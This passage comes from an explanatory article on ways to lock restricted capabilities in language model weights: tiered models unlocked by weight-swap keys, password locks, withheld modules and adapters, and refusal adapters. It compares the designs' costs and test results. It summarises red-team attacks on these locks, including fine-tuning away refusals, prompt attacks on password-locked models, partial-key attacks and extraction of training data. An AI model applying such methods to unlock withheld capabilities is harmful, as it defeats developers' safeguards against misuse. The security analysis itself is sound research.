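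An attacker will not guess such a key, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ of them. But the locked knowledge is still in the weights, and the lock is only a learned refusal. El Feghali and colleagues point out that someone with the weights can remove this refusal by fine-tuning, and that a small number of examples was enough in an earlier study of password-locked models.

Prompts alone can also defeat a password lock. In *LOCKET*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) built password-locked models to compare with their own design. The most successful attack they tried on the password-locked models got something other than a refusal in 68–97% of attempts, depending on the model and the locked subject.

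### How the key rearranges the weights

A Tiered Language Model's key rearranges the model's weights and never appears in the prompt. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and an MLP made up of many neurons. The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges two heads or two neurons from different layers. In the main tests, the swaps cover about 5% of the weights. Anyone who loads the file without applying the key gets the public version.

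A toy model with two layers and four weights shows how this works. In the public arrangement, layer 1 multiplies its input by 2 and adds 3, and layer 2 multiplies the result by 5 and adds 1. The key swaps the two multipliers.

| Arrangement | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | × 2, then + 3 | × 5, then + 1 | 26 |
| Keyed | × 5, then + 3 | × 2, then + 1 | 17 |

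Both rows contain the same four numbers, but the two arrangements produce different calculations. Applying the key a second time restores the public arrangement. The real keys work the same way, according to *TLM-70M*, McGill-NLP's page for one of the researchers' published models.

With N positions and k swaps, the number of possible keys is:

N! ÷ ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!)

The toy model has four positions and one swap, so there are six possible keys. A thousand positions and 25 swaps give more than 10¹¹⁶ possible keys. In one of El Feghali and colleagues' timing tests, the key for a 650-million-weight model swapped 5 pairs of heads and 2,742 pairs of neurons.

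### Training both arrangements

A developer cannot add such a key to a finished model. When the researchers swapped 5% of the weights of Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer therefore has to choose the key first and train the model to work both ways:

1. **Joint pretraining.** The model learns from ordinary public text in both arrangements. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% learn equally from both. Since the public arrangement cannot adjust the swappable weights, it learns to rely on the others.
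2. **Private fine-tuning.** The developer freezes the other 95% and trains the swappable weights on the restricted material, using only the keyed arrangement. A penalty discourages changes that would alter the public version's behaviour.

The second stage minimises this quantity:

L(θ_S) = L_priv(θ_S) + β · R_KL(θ_S)

Here θ_S stands for the swappable weights. L_priv measures how badly the keyed arrangement predicts the restricted text. R_KL measures how far the public arrangement's predictions on ordinary text have moved since pretraining:

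R_KL(θ_S) = average over public text x of KL(p_before(· | x) ‖ p_now(· | x))

The KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities for the next token and is zero when they are identical. The number β sets how much weight training gives to preserving the public version. The researchers used 0.1, so a change that lowered L_priv by 0.05 but raised R_KL by 1 would make the total worse.

The penalty is needed because the public version still contains the swappable weights in their original positions. Without the penalty, fine-tuning those weights for the keyed arrangement could damage the public version.

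### Spanish, instructions and invented people

El Feghali and colleagues pretrained models with 180 million and 650 million weights on English web text. In their first test, they then trained the larger model's keyed arrangement on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. That arrangement got steadily better at predicting Spanish, while the public arrangement did not improve. Neither got worse at English.

The sample outputs show how limited these models are. Asked in Spanish to complete a sentence about the capital of Spain, the public version repeated fragments of the question. The keyed version answered in correct Spanish that the capital was one of the cities of the province of Madrid.

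The second test trained the larger model to follow instructions. On AlpacaEval, where another AI model judges the answers, the keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to more than 85% within 500 training steps, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to about 100%, so the judge apparently compared the arrangements with each other. The result therefore shows that the keyed arrangement did clearly better than the public one, but not that it follows instructions well compared with other models or any other outside standard.

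For the third test, the researchers invented 400 people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. After fine-tuning, the smaller model recalled every fact exactly in its keyed arrangement and none in its public one.

The design can also have several levels. The researchers gave a 180-million-weight model three keys and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. The second key works only with the first, and together they unlock German and Turkish. This suits an organisation with levels of clearance better than it suits a vaccine laboratory and a security firm, which each need a subject that the other should not have. GRAM's modules, by contrast, can be switched on in any combination.

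The researchers chose these tasks as stand-ins because models this small cannot show dangerous abilities. In each case, the restricted material came after pretraining. Both arrangements learn from the public training text, so a developer would still have to filter virology out of it. Exploit writing would be harder to lock because it overlaps with ordinary programming.

### Extra training and the size of the key

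Training both arrangements at every step would roughly double the computation needed for pretraining. The researchers found that the keyed arrangement needs training only once every 20 steps, which adds about 5% to the computation. The public arrangement also needs about 6% more steps to predict text as well as an ordinary model.

Together, these figures mean that training a public version of the same quality takes about 11% more computation. The $100 million training run in the earlier example would cost about $111 million, not counting private fine-tuning, while branching would cost about $104 million. Both measurements come from the 180-million-weight model, so the overhead for a large model could be quite different.

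The key for a 650-million-weight model would take up about 13 KB, roughly 1/860 the size of an adapter with 1% as many weights as the model. For a model with 100 billion weights, the key would take up about 270 KB and the adapter about 2 GB. El Feghali and colleagues chose the 1% adapter because, in the smaller model, it learned Spanish about as well as the keyed arrangement did. The key sizes are estimates for the most compact possible encoding, and the researchers' actual key files are larger.

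This saves an approved user very little. Anyone who has downloaded 200 GB of weights can download another 2 GB.

### Attacks on the published file

El Feghali and colleagues tested three kinds of attack by someone who has all the weights but not the full key. All three targeted or drew on the harmless material described above:

- **Training on part of the private data.** The attacker fine-tuned the public version on half the invented biographies. It learned those but revealed nothing about the other half, just like models that had never seen any of them.
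- **Using part of the key.** Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the correct swaps.
- **Looking for traces in the weights.** Fine-tuning left a statistical pattern that partly revealed which weights the key moves. It did not reveal how the key pairs them.

The first result does not show that a lock can protect a skill. The biographies were invented, so one person's salary can't be inferred from another's, and training on half of them could never have taught the model the rest. With a skill, practice on some examples helps with others, so someone who trains the public version on enough Spanish will teach it Spanish without needing the key. The lock can at best stop an attacker from extracting what the developer put in, and the attacker may still be able to teach the model the same ability from other sources.

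El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof of security, and they say that an attacker with substantial computing power might combine several methods. They also say the traces in the weights could be a starting point for stronger attacks.

Since the paper came out on 19 June 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger test or an independent attempt to break the lock. The researchers have released more models, and McGill-NLP lists eight sizes from 20 million to 650 million weights. For the 70-million-weight model, they published the key with the weights so that anyone can try both versions.

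### What outside scientists could study

Classifiers cannot protect published weights, but a developer with a dependable key could publish one file and keep the restricted version locked. Scientists could then study the public version in every way that open weights allow.

Without the key, outsiders could not run the restricted version or check the developer's claims about it, because they would have all its numbers but not the order in which those numbers work. El Feghali and colleagues object that hiding an adapter prevents outsiders from studying a restricted capability, including how it works inside the model. Hiding the key has almost the same effect. To allow such study, a developer would have to give some researchers the key, just as it would have to give them an adapter.

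For public research, a Tiered Language Model offers little more than a filtered model with a secret adapter does, and it adds a risk. Attackers have nothing to unlock if the adapter stays on the developer's machines, but anyone who downloads a Tiered Language Model has a copy of the locked capability and unlimited time to try to unlock it.

### A key that the developer cannot replace

The case for self-hosting is stronger because approved users could enter the key on their own machines, even on a network with no internet connection. But as with any self-hosted copy, the developer could not monitor them or cut off their access.

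A leaked key would be worse than a leaked password. A hosted service can issue a new password, but a Tiered Language Model is pretrained to work with one particular key. To change the key, the developer would have to train another model, and the leaked key would still unlock every copy of the original. The key is also small enough to email, at 270 KB, whereas stealing a separate restricted model with 100 billion weights would mean moving about 200 GB.

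In the basic design, all approved users at one level have the same key, so a leaked key can't be traced to the person who leaked it. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, using a scheme for smaller deep-learning services. Everyone receives the same scrambled model. The owner derives a separate key for each user from a master key, and uses it to encrypt the secret values that make the model work. The owner can then add a user by issuing one new credential, without changing the model.

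A developer could distribute the key to a Tiered Language Model in the same way, and a stolen credential would identify the customer who lost it. But every credential protects the same secret values, so a customer could copy them after decryption and pass them on without leaving a trace. The developer could keep the values inside protected hardware, but *TEE.fail* defeated that kind of protection.

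The design is therefore better suited to material whose leak would be damaging but tolerable, such as a company's licensed data, than to abilities like those of Mythos.

### Serving both versions from one copy

A Tiered Language Model needs only one set of weights in memory for both versions. An idle replica could also serve whichever version was short of capacity, which would eliminate the need for most of the spare replicas that a separate restricted version requires.

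The researchers' software switches versions by moving the weights in memory. On an H100 processor, this took less than 2 milliseconds for a 650-million-weight model and about 41 milliseconds for one with 30 billion. At the larger size, they timed only the switch and did not train a tiered model. If a replica alternated between two versions of the larger model, running each for three seconds at a time, switching would take up just over 1% of its time. Switching for every token would be much too slow.

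While a replica's weights are arranged for one version, it can process only that version's requests. A restricted version with few users would therefore still have small batches, and its users would have to wait their turn. El Feghali and colleagues suggest leaving the weights in place and giving the software an index of where to read them for each request, so that public and keyed requests could share a batch.

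They have not built or measured this. The two groups of requests would still need different heads and neurons at the affected layers, so the processor would have to split part of its work. With adapters, small differences of this kind can slow a model by much more than their size suggests. The two versions would probably also need separate KV caches.

The saving would be small compared with Anthropic's current arrangement, in which the two versions already share their weights and can share batches.

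### Designs that withhold part of the model

Other researchers divide the model into parts and control who gets each one. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts from a public model with 7 billion weights, copies its MLPs to make a new module, and trains only that module on its own data. The public part stays frozen, which helps separately trained modules work together. A router chooses which modules process each token.

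The finished model had a public part and seven modules, with 37 billion weights in total. Its average score on 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public part alone. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

A developer could use the same structure for access control by publishing the public part and sending a virology module only to approved laboratories. Each module has about 4.3 billion weights, based on the totals above, so it could hold much more than a typical adapter. The model would run more slowly for the approved laboratory. A smaller FlexOlmo model with three active modules needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary 7-billion-weight model.

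FlexOlmo guarantees that removing a module removes the influence of its data, provided that the same material is not in the public training text. However, someone who has the module can extract some of that data. With the mathematics module included, an extraction attack recovered 0.7% of the sampled training documents, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on them. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that the router entry for each module reveals an average of the module's private data, so a developer that withholds a module should withhold its entry too. *FlexMoRE* (2026) tests replacing the full-size modules with low-rank adapters, which would leave less to store and send.

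In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) had already used one adapter for each group of restricted documents. For each question, the system looks for the most relevant adapter among those the user is allowed to access. In a hospital, it could draw on patient records to answer a cardiologist's question about the cost of a visit, but only on payroll and supply records to answer the same question from the finance office.

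They tested this on four models with about 7 billion weights by asking each to complete documents from 21 websites. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Llama 2's perplexity was 2.4 with access to the right adapter and 15.2 without it. Part of this gap may come from using the wrong adapter, because the restricted user got the best remaining adapter rather than the plain base model. The system also chose the wrong adapter in 19–31% of cases even when the user had access to all of them.

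If an organisation has to delete some documents, it retrains only the adapter that was trained on them. That adapter has less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model. *AC-LoRA* applies the same principle to company chatbots, and *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses a secret token to select the adapter for each request.

In Locket, the system that He and colleagues compared with password locks, the provider keeps a complete model and trains one adapter for each feature it wants to sell, such as mathematics. Each adapter makes the model refuse questions of that kind. When a customer logs in, the provider attaches the adapters for every feature the customer has not paid for.

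At first, combining several of these adapters made the model answer "Sorry, sorry" to everything. He and colleagues solved this by limiting the combined adapters' strength to that of the strongest single one, or slightly less. The models then refused every test question on locked features, and performance on unlocked features fell by at most 7%. The attack that defeated password locks in most attempts succeeded against Locket in 3–5%. The tested subjects are fairly easy to tell apart, and performance fell most where two of them, mathematics and general knowledge, overlapped.

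Locket works only in a hosted service, as its designers acknowledge. Anyone who had the complete model could run it without the adapters.

| Design | What the developer must withhold | What the published file would contain | What tests have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered Language Model | A short key | The restricted capability, in the wrong order | Separation in models with up to 650 million weights, and resistance to a few attacks |
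| SudoLM | A password of 10 tokens | The restricted knowledge, behind a trained refusal | Control by password, though attackers have broken similar locks |
| FlexOlmo | The restricted module and its router entry | The public part only | Removable modules in a model with 37 billion weights, but no test of retraining by an attacker |
| AdapterSwap | The restricted adapters | The base model only | Much worse completion of restricted documents in models with about 7 billion weights |
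| Locket | The complete model | Nothing, since the design requires a hosted service | Refusal of all locked test questions, with few successful attacks |

FlexOlmo and AdapterSwap are easier to defend than a Tiered Language Model because their published files don't contain the restricted part. An attacker has to steal that part or train a replacement. Approved users can run either design locally, but a leaked module or adapter, like a leaked key, can't be recalled.
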